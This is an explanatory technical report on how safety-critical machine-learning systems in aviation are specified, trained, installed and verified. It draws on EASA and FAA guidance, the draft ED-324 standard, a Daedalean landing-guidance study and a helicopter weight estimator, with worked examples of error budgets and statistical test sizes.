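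Experience from one place only partly carries over to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to a new operating area. Under its assumptions, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area replaced about 120 in the new one. The example was also favourable because adverse scenarios were more common in the old area (14%) than in the new one (9%). An airline moving a vision system from a dry airport to a snowy one could not claim the same ratio.

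Operators could also deploy a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal for doing this by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, assessors predict failure-free operation only for a limited period, and safe operation in that period supports a longer prediction for the next. This avoids having to prove the final failure rate before the first flight. But the first passengers face more uncertainty than later ones, so the early stages need to be limited to operations where a failure would do little harm.

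### From a hazard target to a model metric

Machine-learning teams usually count errors per image, while safety assessors count failures per flight hour or per landing. The same error rate per image can produce very different results per landing. If a camera takes 300 images during the last 30 seconds of an approach, the network might misread one image in 1,000 on average. If those errors fall at random, about a quarter of approaches contain at least one, but if they all come together, one approach in 1,000 may consist entirely of misread images and the rest have no errors. Simple software can filter out a single misread image, but when every image in an approach is misread, nothing in the image stream can correct the error.

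Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a method for converting one kind of count to the other. The example is an emergency braking system that watches for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew before they pass one. The crew is still responsible for seeing the sign, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as minor. Pai considers only the warning, not automatic braking.

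| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Warning function | At most 10⁻³ failures per flight hour |
| Sign detector's share, after the fault analysis | At most 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| One taxi operation, allowing for two signs per flight | At most 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Decision over 12 images | Confirm a sign after at least 6 detections |
| Single image | Miss the sign at most 10% of the time |

The number of images, 12, is calculated from the aircraft's stopping distance. The system must first detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away, and the aircraft may be taxiing at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The aircraft travels 46 metres if the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, long enough to take 12 images at ten per second.

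The last step in the table uses the binomial formula, the usual formula for counting successes in independent trials. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, the system fails when 7 or more of the 12 images are misses:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1 for a margin, which lowers the failure probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image in ten can therefore meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. Changing the decision rule changes the allowed miss rate per image, to about 0.17 if five detections confirm a sign and about 0.09 if seven are required. A looser rule would presumably raise more false alarms, but Pai has not yet included these and says the present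 requirements are more optimistic than they should be.

The calculation is valid only if the images are independent trials, and Pai states that they are not. Consecutive images show the same sign in the same light a tenth of a second apart, so a network that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the worst case, the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none, so a miss rate of 10% per image becomes 10% per sign, which is 500 times the target.

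A much milder problem can also break the limit. Suppose low sun makes the network miss half the images on one approach in 100, while it misses 9.5% of them on the rest. Its average miss rate is just under 10%, which meets the requirement for single images. But on the low-sun approaches, the network misses 7 or more of the 12 images 39% of the time, even if the misses are otherwise independent. Across all approaches, the system then misses about four signs in 1,000, nearly 20 times the target.

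Pai argues that engineers may use the binomial formula to set the requirements but must not use it to verify them. He defends the first use by arguing that random errors lie between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour, and that the figures meet the target by construction. The low-sun example shows why the formula must not be used for verification. Testers have to count missed signs over whole approaches, using real sequences of images, and treat the figure per image as a guide for the people who train the network. With no misses, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches to show the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. That programme is large but feasible, and it covers a failure in one of the mildest severity classes.

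### Redundant channels and shared failures

Designers who need a lower failure rate than one network can achieve often use several. Suppose three networks judge whether the runway is clear, each is wrong once in 1,000 landings, and the aircraft follows the majority. The system fails if at least two are wrong on the same landing. If their errors are independent, the probability that any given pair is wrong is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. There are three pairs, so the probability of system failure is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per landing.

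Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as spray on the runway. The shared cause strikes once in 10,000 landings, and the majority is then wrong whenever it does:

P(failure) ≈ 10⁻⁴ + 3 × (9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁴

This is 34 times the figure for independent channels. Independent failures now add little to the total, so a fourth channel with the same weakness would barely help. Even if only one failure in 100 were shared, the system would fail about four times as often as first calculated.

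There is good evidence that separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason, given by Rushby, is that a case on which one channel fails is probably difficult, so the other channels are more likely to fail on it too. Networks trained on the same pictures can also fail together because their training data lacks the same examples.

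A team that has never seen two channels fail at once still cannot safely assume that they fail independently. In another example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independent versions would fail together at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably still not show a joint failure. The team would have to test the complete system for joint failures, and the test-time formula applies to that testing too. Showing a failure rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ per landing takes about a million landings without a failure.

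Designers can reduce shared failures by giving the channels different sensors, training data and methods, but they must still estimate what remains. Rushby describes one combination for which multiplying probabilities is valid, in which the second channel is simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect. The system's failure probability is then at most the first channel's failure probability multiplied by the second's probability of being imperfect. If a network fails once in 1,000 demands and the conventional channel paired with it has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any dangerous flaw, the system's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶ per demand.

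### Six characteristics the FAA wants specified

A single error rate leaves out other properties that affect whether a model is safe to use. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in technical meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The sample criteria below use invented numbers and apply to the frozen network that computes fuel quantity from tank sensors.

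| Characteristic | Meaning | Sample criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Within 1% of tank capacity for 99% of the reference readings |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD, and what it does outside | Inside, a figure between empty and full; outside, a "no reading" flag |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Wrong by more than 2% of capacity on at most one flight in 1,000 |
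| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | The limit on expected error holds with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A change of 1 mm in one sensor's reading moves the output by at most 0.2% of capacity |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid input values | Data for every combination of fuel level, pitch and bank, in steps of set size |

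Precision and expected error are easy to confuse. A model can agree closely with the data its developers used and still do badly on new flights, so a criterion for precision does not replace one for expected error. Confidence is defined more loosely. It could refer to the evidence for the model as a whole, as in the table, or to a margin of uncertainty that the model attaches to each reading. An applicant would need to agree with the FAA on which meaning applies.

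Sensitivity and completeness cover problems the error rate cannot show. Flights with unusual combinations of pitch and bank may be too rare to affect the average, but a model with no data for those flights could give a wildly wrong figure. The characteristics also concern the finished model more than the steps that produced it, and the FAA and the standards committees differ on that choice.

### "As good as a human pilot"

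Some people would set all these figures aside and require the system to do at least as well as a human pilot. This standard is appealing because pilots can recognise a fuel truck without a written specification, and passengers already accept the risk that a pilot will sometimes fail to recognise one.

Pilot performance is a poor basis for setting the limit itself. It varies with experience, fatigue and weather, and a tired average pilot sets a much lower standard than a rested test pilot. Pilots' error rates on single tasks are also hard to measure. If researchers watched 10,000 approaches and counted ten missed hazards, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000. A limit based on that rate would be uncertain by a factor of almost four before anyone had tested the software.

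The human standard could also be less strict than the existing one for the most severe failures. If pilots had caused all the serious accidents in Rushby's historical figures that were not caused by system failures, their rate would have been about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 900 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. A manufacturer that used software to take over a pilot's task could then argue for a much weaker requirement than for any other equipment on the aircraft.

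Equal error rates for pilots and a network would not mean equal risk either. Two pilots may notice different things in the same scene, and one can correct the other. Every copy of a frozen network in the fleet has the same blind spot, so unusual weather could cause errors on many aircraft the first time it occurs.

Human ability is more useful for deciding which inputs a system must handle. Pai cites machine vision research that bases reliability requirements on the image changes that don't affect human performance. If a pilot can still read a sign through light rain, the network should read it too. Developers can then justify the limits of their test conditions without tying the error rate to human mistakes.

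For a system that assists a pilot, the more relevant measure is how well it performs when the pilot has failed. If the crew and the braking system each miss one sign in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same sign only once in a million encounters. But if they always miss the same signs, perhaps in fog, the system prevents no accidents. A criterion for the system should therefore set a separate limit on misses in glare, darkness, poor visibility and other conditions in which crews are known to miss signs.

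## Building from data: operating conditions, training and installation

After setting its acceptance criteria, a team must build a model that meets them. Reviewers cannot tell from a network's weights whether a training picture was mislabelled or a type of weather was missing from the data, so they have to look for mistakes in how the network was built.

EASA calls this learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as all the actions that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, worked out a sequence for these actions in a joint project that ended in 2020. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari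 Bravo and colleagues, 2021) then applied this sequence to a landing system that Daedalean studied with the FAA.

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with design down the left side and testing up the right. The W-shaped process joins two Vs, the first for training a model from data and verifying it, and the second for installing that model on the aircraft's computer and verifying it there.

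| Step | Evidence | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the machine learning constituent | Measurable limits, traced to the system requirements | A wrong or missing intention; a limit chosen to fit the results |
| Operational design domain | Parameters with their ranges and distributions | Conditions that the aircraft meets but the data lack |
| Data collection and labelling | Labelled data, with records of their source and checks | Wrong labels, sensor faults, unrepresentative samples |
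| Separation of the data | Records that no test data entered training or validation | A good score on examples the model already knows |
| Training | The settings, purpose and result of every experiment | Memorised examples; results nobody can reproduce |
| Model verification | Test scores and an analysis of the errors | Poor generalisation; systematic failures |
| Installation | An exact description of the model and its conversion to code | Unintended changes to the calculation |
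| Verification on the aircraft computer | Comparison with the trained model; time and memory use | Rounding differences, missed deadlines |
| Independent check of data and learning | An audit of the data sets and records | Misuse of the test data; an ODD that does not match the requirements |

The team may go back a step, for example to collect more pictures when training goes badly. It must then work out whether its existing evidence is still valid.

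### EASA's guidance and an unpublished standard

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for learning assurance. The paper is not binding, but EASA may refer to it when agreeing the terms of a particular certification project. The objectives specify what applicants should show, such as the parameters of the ODD and the structure of the model, but let them choose the method. This leaves applicants unsure what will be enough, so EASA managed a two-year research project to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report describes the project.

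EASA released the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA, it is the last concept paper planned under the current AI roadmap. Issue 03 extends the technical guidance to the additional techniques and more autonomous systems described earlier. The regulatory proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, would instead create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA hopes to extend this framework to other parts of aviation later.

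Industry is preparing its own, more detailed process. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE describe the seventh draft of the standard by that name. The draft covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, and only up to DAL C, so an applicant whose hazard assessment gives DAL A or B cannot use it. It also excludes information security and human factors.

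The draft applies to a machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need, treated as a single unit for assurance. Including the data processing matters because a good model will give wrong answers if the software that prepares its inputs scales a sensor reading incorrectly.

The joint committee has not yet published the standard, ED-324. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee later aimed for June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Companies that follow the draft now may have to redo some of their evidence if the final text differs.

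### Requirements and the operational design domain

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews work out a cautious total from estimates for the aircraft, crew, fuel and load. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe a network from Airbus Helicopters that estimates the weight at take-off. It uses 14 measurements, including speed, altitude and engine power, each taken 25 times at half-second intervals. They assumed the function would need DAL C.

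Nobody can write down the correct weight for every set of readings, so the team wrote statistical requirements. The mean absolute error had to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the estimates account for, had to be above 80%. Each figure for the whole ODD had to have a 99% probability of being within 5% of its value on the test data.

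These requirements limit the average error but not the worst one. A network could meet them and still, on rare occasions, badly underestimate the weight of an overloaded helicopter. If the crew relied on the network to warn them of overloading, the team would need a separate limit on large underestimates.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine learning constituent. Carmakers use "ODD" for the whole system's domain, which can confuse engineers who move between industries. The constituent's ODD has to be more detailed because developers use it to decide which data to collect. Werner and colleagues developed a way to write both domains as tables and applied it to a collision-avoidance system. Their ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, but the added detail does not prove that it is complete.

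Balduzzi and colleagues set these limits for the landing camera. The last column suggests gaps that a team might look for.

| Parameter | Range | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the start of the runway | 0.3–2 nautical miles | Distant runways that fill few pixels |
| Height above ground | 100–2,300 ft | Runways on high ground |
| Angle of the approach path | 2.5–8° | Steep approaches |
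| Sideways deviation | Up to 5° | Large deviations at short range |
| Camera direction relative to the runway | Up to 30° | Strong crosswinds |
| Pitch and roll | Up to 20° and 30° | Turns close to the runway |
| Height of the sun | More than 5° above the horizon | Sun straight ahead |
| Visibility | At least 4 km | Haze combined with low sun |
| Season | All | Snow beside a cleared runway |
| Runway | Active, hard, clearly marked and in the database | Unusual widths or parallel runways |

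The simplest way to find a gap is to divide each range into bands and count the examples in every combination. If a team uses five bands for distance, three for visibility and four each for path angle, sideways deviation, sun height and sun direction, there are 3,840 combinations. An approach in steady conditions passes through all five distance bands but stays in the same band for everything else, so filling every combination would take at least 768 approaches, and those would cover only one runway in one season. No small team will fly that many, so engineers have to decide which combinations could plausibly confuse the network and collect those first.

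Counting each parameter separately would hide most of these gaps. A data set could contain many approaches in low sun and many steep approaches but no steep approach in low sun. Separate ranges can also include conditions that hardly ever occur. At two nautical miles on an 8° path over level ground, an aircraft is about 1,730 feet up, so the top of the height range occurs only where the ground lies well below the runway.

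Developers can also search for conditions that nobody thought to list by grouping a large collection of unlabelled pictures by similarity and looking for groups that have no counterpart in the training data. This takes little work because nobody has to label the pictures, but a person must still work out what the pictures in a group have in common.

Some gaps arise because the listed conditions describe what a pilot sees, while the network receives only the camera's picture. Daedalean's camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures looked darker than the scene looked to human eyes. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore suggest adding measurements of the picture, such as brightness and contrast, to the ODD.

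Once the team finds a gap, it can collect more data or narrow the ODD. The weight estimator's design allows narrower limits where data are scarce or the network performs badly, and simple rules mark its output as invalid outside those limits. A second model in the system looks for unfamiliar combinations of readings. The draft standard does not cover this model because it uses unsupervised learning, although the model would help protect a network that the standard does cover.

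### Labels, separate data sets and training

Each training example pairs an input with the correct answer, or something close to it. Small labelling errors do little harm if they average out to zero, but consistent errors are dangerous. If every annotator marks the start of the runway slightly too close, the network will learn the same mistake, and test pictures labelled in the same way will not reveal it. The team can catch such errors by comparing some labels with an independent source, such as surveyed runway coordinates.

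Developers divide the examples into three sets. They adjust the weights on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and save the test set for the model they choose. They need the test set because picking the model with the best validation score favors models that were lucky on the validation set. Suppose 100 unrelated models would each misread 10% of all pictures. On 1,000 validation pictures, the luckiest would probably misread only about 7.6%, but its error rate on new pictures would be about 10%.

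How the team divides the data matters as much as having three sets. During the 87 seconds or so that an aircraft at 70 knots takes to fly from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, a camera taking six pictures a second, like Daedalean's, records more than 500. If developers divided these pictures among the sets at random, most test pictures would have a near-copy in the training set. Developers should therefore put all the pictures from one approach in the same set and use some runways only in the test set.

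Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements. This keeps the test data away from the developers and shows whether the two teams understand the ODD the same way.

Before training starts, developers set the measures of success, the target values and the kinds of model they will consider. They then record the purpose, expected result and settings of each experiment, so a reviewer can reproduce the model and see whether the targets changed. The training software may not meet aviation standards. How much assurance it needs depends on how thoroughly the team checks the trained model.

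The statistical theory of learning connects the error measured in development, E_in, with the average error on unseen inputs from the ODD, E_out. A typical guarantee has the form

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is more than a 95% chance that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one. More data allow a smaller ε, and a more complex kind of model needs more data for the same guarantee. The formula assumes that the examples are sampled at random from the conditions in service. If the data include no pictures taken in low sun, adding midday pictures will not make the guarantee valid for low sun.

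Model verification then uses the saved test set to look for a drop in performance and for patterns in the errors, with techniques that range from added noise to mathematical proof. On 2,110 test samples, the weight estimator's mean error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, and R² was 84.9%. The team calculated how many samples it needed from

n > (2.576σ / (0.05 × MAE))²

MAE is the mean absolute error, σ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors, and 2.576 is the value for 99% confidence under a normal curve. The result was 1,811, so the test set was just large enough. The formula also assumes that samples are independent, but repeated take-offs by the same helicopter on similar missions would not be.

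### Putting the trained model on the aircraft computer

Developers usually train networks on powerful graphics processors, using software that aircraft don't carry. To install a network on an aircraft, they may have to store its numbers with fewer digits, combine several operations into one, or remove weights that have little effect. Each change can alter the network's output, so earlier test results may not apply to the installed version.

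The work that Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) describe in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* tackles this problem. The installed model preserves the semantics of the trained one if it still meets every requirement that the trained one met. They distinguish four levels of detail at which engineers can specify the calculation:

- the mathematics alone
- the number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it
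- the order of every addition and multiplication
- the use of the processor's hardware, including where it rounds

The hardware can change the result even when the format and order are the same. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. Some processors have an instruction that multiplies and adds, rounding only at the end, and they would give 0.0088. The second answer is more accurate, but it differs from the one the team tested.

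Valot and colleagues set an error budget for small differences between the trained and installed models' outputs. If the installed output never differs from the trained output by more than ε, its mean absolute error can rise by at most ε. An earlier weight estimator had a mean error of 0.053 on the model's internal scale, and the limit was 0.07, which left a budget of 0.017. They repeated the calculation for each requirement and used the smallest budget, 0.008, which came from the R² requirement. They then ran 4,288 samples in different number formats.

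| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit result was the same on an ordinary server and on an NXP processor designed for embedded systems. Bfloat16 has only 8 bits of precision, compared with 11 in the usual 16-bit format, but both formats use 16 bits, so checking only the number of bits would not have revealed the difference.

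The budget for R² is less safe than it looks. The formula behind it allows R² to fall by

(ε² + 2ε × |bias|) / variance of the true values

where the bias is the model's average error, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. This is valid if the installation differences are unrelated to the model's own errors. In the worst case, every difference makes an existing error larger, and the mean absolute error of 0.053 has to replace the bias of 0.017. The budget then falls from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 32-bit version still passes easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version has almost no margin left.

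The comparison also does not prove that larger differences never occur, because it covers only the samples the team ran. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could prove a limit or estimate the probability of exceeding it. EASA's guidance calls for checking an installation on the test set, but they question whether that is the right sample. The test set represents normal flights, and the largest rounding differences could occur with unusual inputs.

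For the newer weight estimator, Valot and colleagues required the installed model's outputs to match the trained model's bit for bit, so that the accuracy results for the trained model would also apply to the installed one. Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format achieved this on the test data. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, and its outputs matched once the team told the compiler to avoid that instruction. A small network on a simple processor can therefore match exactly, but this may be much harder for a large vision network on parallel hardware.

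The team also adapted the network's design for installation. The usual form uses exponential functions, which are slow to calculate, and some of its intermediate values have no upper limit. They replaced these functions with simple limits that keep the values between 0 and 1. This changes the model's behaviour, so developers may have to train it further and repeat the accuracy tests. It is better to make such changes before final verification than to find out they are needed once the model is on the aircraft's computer.

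The team kept the weights in a data file separate from the code and gave the file a checksum, a number used to detect accidental changes. After retraining, engineers can replace the weights without repeating the work on the code, but they must still verify the new model.

The network also had to finish its calculation within one millisecond. The team measured its speed on two aircraft-type processors and concluded that it was fast enough. The program always runs the same number of steps, so its own timing varies little. However, other programs can delay it by competing for memory, and a full certification project would need to calculate the longest possible running time, which the measurements do not provide.

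### The FAA and Daedalean landing study

Daedalean's landing system used a 12.3-megapixel camera under the wing of a small Cessna 182. One neural network found the runway, and conventional software followed it from picture to picture. A second network examined a 128-by-128-pixel section around the runway and measured six features of the runway's shape, such as the angle between its sides. Conventional software combined these measurements with the runway's known width to calculate the aircraft's position, and smoothed the result.

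The network predicted the runway's outline instead of the position, so a pilot or test engineer could check its answer by eye without understanding its weights. If the outline on the display matched the runway in the picture, the position was also right, provided the database held the correct runway width.

On 31 March 2021, the team flew 18 test approaches in Florida with FAA staff watching, and also ran the system on the final landings at its base. The training data came from European runways and some of the Florida ones. It included 25 approaches to one test runway, two to another and none to the two runways at Vero Beach.

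| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Regular approach to the runway with 25 training approaches | Guidance from 1.9 nautical miles; mostly within 0.3° of GPS |
| Sharp turns on two approaches to the same runway | Lost the runway briefly, then found it again |
| Four approaches to an unseen runway with another beside it | Two worked; on two the system could not settle on the target and gave no guidance |
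| Three approaches to the other unseen runway, in severe glare | Performed well, but slightly underestimated distance and height |
| Seven evening approaches to the runway with two training approaches | Guidance began later as the light faded, but always more than 1 nautical mile out |
| Final landing in low light, well outside the ODD | Did not detect the runway |

The three approaches in glare are the best evidence that the network had learned what runways look like in general. Most of the failures had causes outside the network. The prototype computer could search for the runway only once every 1.4 seconds, which was too slow during sharp turns. The distance error occurred because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. A width that is 5% too small makes the aircraft seem 5% too close and too low while leaving the approach angle almost unchanged. Even a perfect network could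 not have prevented this error, which is why the W-shaped process includes tests of the complete system.

Between airports, the network once briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. The water and bridges resembled a runway with a marked start and end. A data set mostly of approaches would contain few such scenes, so the team would also need pictures of things that look like runways but aren't.

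The evening flight also showed why the ODD needs limits based on the image. FAA pilots reported seeing the runway when the system could not detect it, but the system gave useful guidance on some approaches after sunset, which were outside its ODD. Those approaches suggest some margin, but they cannot count as evidence for daytime operation.

The flights could not establish how accurate or reliable the system was. GPS was the only reference, and its assumed uncertainty of 10 metres corresponds to almost 0.4° at the end of the guided approach. Even 18 approaches without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 15%.

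The system on the aircraft also differed from the one in the safety analysis. The detector for pictures unlike the training data was unfinished, so the team switched it off. The position filter contained extra checks, and the final product was to use a faster computer. Daedalean's own staff wrote the report, and the FAA published it without adopting it as policy. The study therefore shows that a company can carry out the W-shaped process on a real system, but not that an authority would accept the resulting evidence.

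Balduzzi and colleagues considered two uses for the system: advising a pilot and guiding the autopilot of a fully autonomous aircraft. An autopilot might try to land on a falsely detected runway that a pilot could ignore. The draft standard's limit of DAL C could allow some advisory uses but would exclude any function whose failure could be catastrophic. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) continues the work on assuring such functions.

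## Verifying the trained model

After freezing a model's weights, developers must show that the model is good enough. Teams testing ordinary software use structural coverage to see what their tests missed, but a single picture can exercise all the code that runs a neural network. Engineers therefore propose three other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
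|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests on unseen data | The average error rate in conditions like those of the test | Where the errors occur, how bad the worst one is, and how the model does in other conditions |
| Robustness tests | Whether certain disturbances change the model's answers to certain inputs | Disturbances and inputs that nobody tried |
| Mathematical proof | That no input in a stated range breaks a stated rule | Whether the range and the rule are the right ones |

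In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, Cofer (2023) lists where unintended behaviour can appear. A network may fail to generalise to inputs that lie between its training examples. It may lack stability, so that a slight change to a familiar input produces a very different output. It may also lack robustness, which Cofer defines as sound behaviour near the boundary of the ODD. Many researchers also use "robustness" to mean stability, and robustness tests usually cover both.

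### Statistical tests on unseen data

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. For a test on n independent examples,

P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To know the error rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the team sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

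For a margin of 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. The logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives about 38,000 examples. Lowering the confidence to 95% would still require about 18,400 examples. At 99.9% confidence, a margin ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many examples, or 3.8 million.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any true error rate, so it requires more test data than necessary when errors are rare. If a network misreads 0.5% of 38,000 test pictures, the inequality shows only that the true rate is below 1.5%, while a binomial calculation puts it between roughly 0.4% and 0.6%. If the network made no errors, about 690 examples would be enough to show with 99.9% confidence that its error rate was below 1%. A team that must meet a low error limit should therefore use the binomial calculation.

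Both calculations require developers to fix the model before they see the test data. If they pick the best of k models on the same data, the formula becomes n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²), and with 100 candidates they need about 61,000 examples instead of 38,000. Training also chooses among candidates, which are all the possible settings of the network's weights. A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2⁴¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With that number as k, developers would need about 1.4 billion examples to estimate the true error to within 0.01 from the error on the training data. For 3.8 million weights, they would need about 420 billion.

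Researchers have found tighter bounds than this crude one, but none tight enough for large networks. EASA's joint studies with Daedalean, CoDANN I and II, provided the landing system that EASA uses as an example in its guidance. Objective LM-04 of that guidance calls for numerical generalisation bounds. Yet, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) points out, EASA also acknowledges in the guidance that bounds from statistical learning theory are typically too loose for large networks.

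According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's research project on learning assurance, MLEAP, therefore had to find practical ways to demonstrate such bounds. The draft guidance of June 2026 splits the objective into a bound applicants derive in advance and another they verify afterwards. Christensen and colleagues judge that learning theory still cannot supply the advance bound for large networks. For now, a usable figure has to come from a separate test set.

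Errors on successive camera pictures tend to occur together, as with the no-entry signs, because the scene and the light hardly change. A large set of pictures is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests. Daedalean's landing camera could record 38,000 pictures in less than two hours, but at about 520 pictures per approach, they would come from only 73 approaches.

Statisticians often estimate the effect with the formula

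effective number of examples = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pictures per approach and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same approach. With ρ at only 0.1, the 38,000 pictures are worth about 720 independent ones. In the worst case, when the network gets every picture in an approach right or every one wrong, they are worth 73, and Hoeffding's margin grows from 0.01 to 0.23. To restore the original margin without any assumption about the correlation, the team would need 38,000 approaches. Those approaches would have to vary in runway, weather and season too, because 500 landings at one airport on one sunny day also have a great deal in common.

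### Robustness tests

In a robustness test, testers disturb an input that the model handles correctly and check whether its answer changes. For a runway camera, they might add noise, blur or darken the picture, or simulate spray on the lens. For a fuel gauge, they might shift one sensor reading or move the aircraft's pitch to the edge of the ODD. A test set of ordinary flights might never reveal how such disturbances affect the answer.

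Random noise is a weak test of stability. For example, a unit might compute a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with every weight equal to either 0.05 or −0.05. Raising or lowering each value at random by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture, typically shifts the sum by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the sum rises by about 0.6, roughly 55 times as much, though the picture still looks the same to a person.

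Testers therefore search for the most damaging change. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates which small change to each input most raises the score of a wrong answer. It makes that change, resets any value beyond the permitted limit to that limit, and repeats. Ordinary sensor noise would almost never produce such a combination of changes, so a failure found this way adds little to the expected error rate. But it does confirm that this particular network has the sensitivity to slight changes that Redman and colleagues warned about.

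A single violation proves that a trained model breaks a rule, but failing to find one does not prove that the model obeys it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual contest between verification tools, provides good evidence of this. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the permitted inputs, refines the most extreme results, and concludes that a rule holds if it finds no violation. Under the strictest scoring, 55 of its results were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The number rose to 437 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples within a rounding tolerance of one in a million. Many of the violations that SobolBox missed and other tools found were therefore tiny.

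Requirements can also specify how a network's output should respond when its inputs change. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor data. Some requirements limit how far the estimate may move when up to 16 sensor values shift by between 5% and 40%. Others require that signs of more wear never lengthen the predicted life. Engineers can write such requirements without knowing the correct remaining life for any set of readings.

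### How a network becomes a constraint problem

Mathematical proof covers every input in a range, including those no tester would think of. It is possible because many networks are built from simple units. A common one, the ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. It therefore has two states, and in each its output is a linear function of its inputs.

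Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verification tool looks for a violation, which would be an x in that range with y greater than 1. It can consider the four combinations of states separately:

- If only the first unit is on, y equals x, which is at most 1.
- If only the second is on, y equals −x, which is also at most 1.
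- If both are on or both are off, x must be 0, so y is 0.

No combination allows a violation, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many values in the range. Each case is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers have been able to solve since the 1940s using the simplex method.

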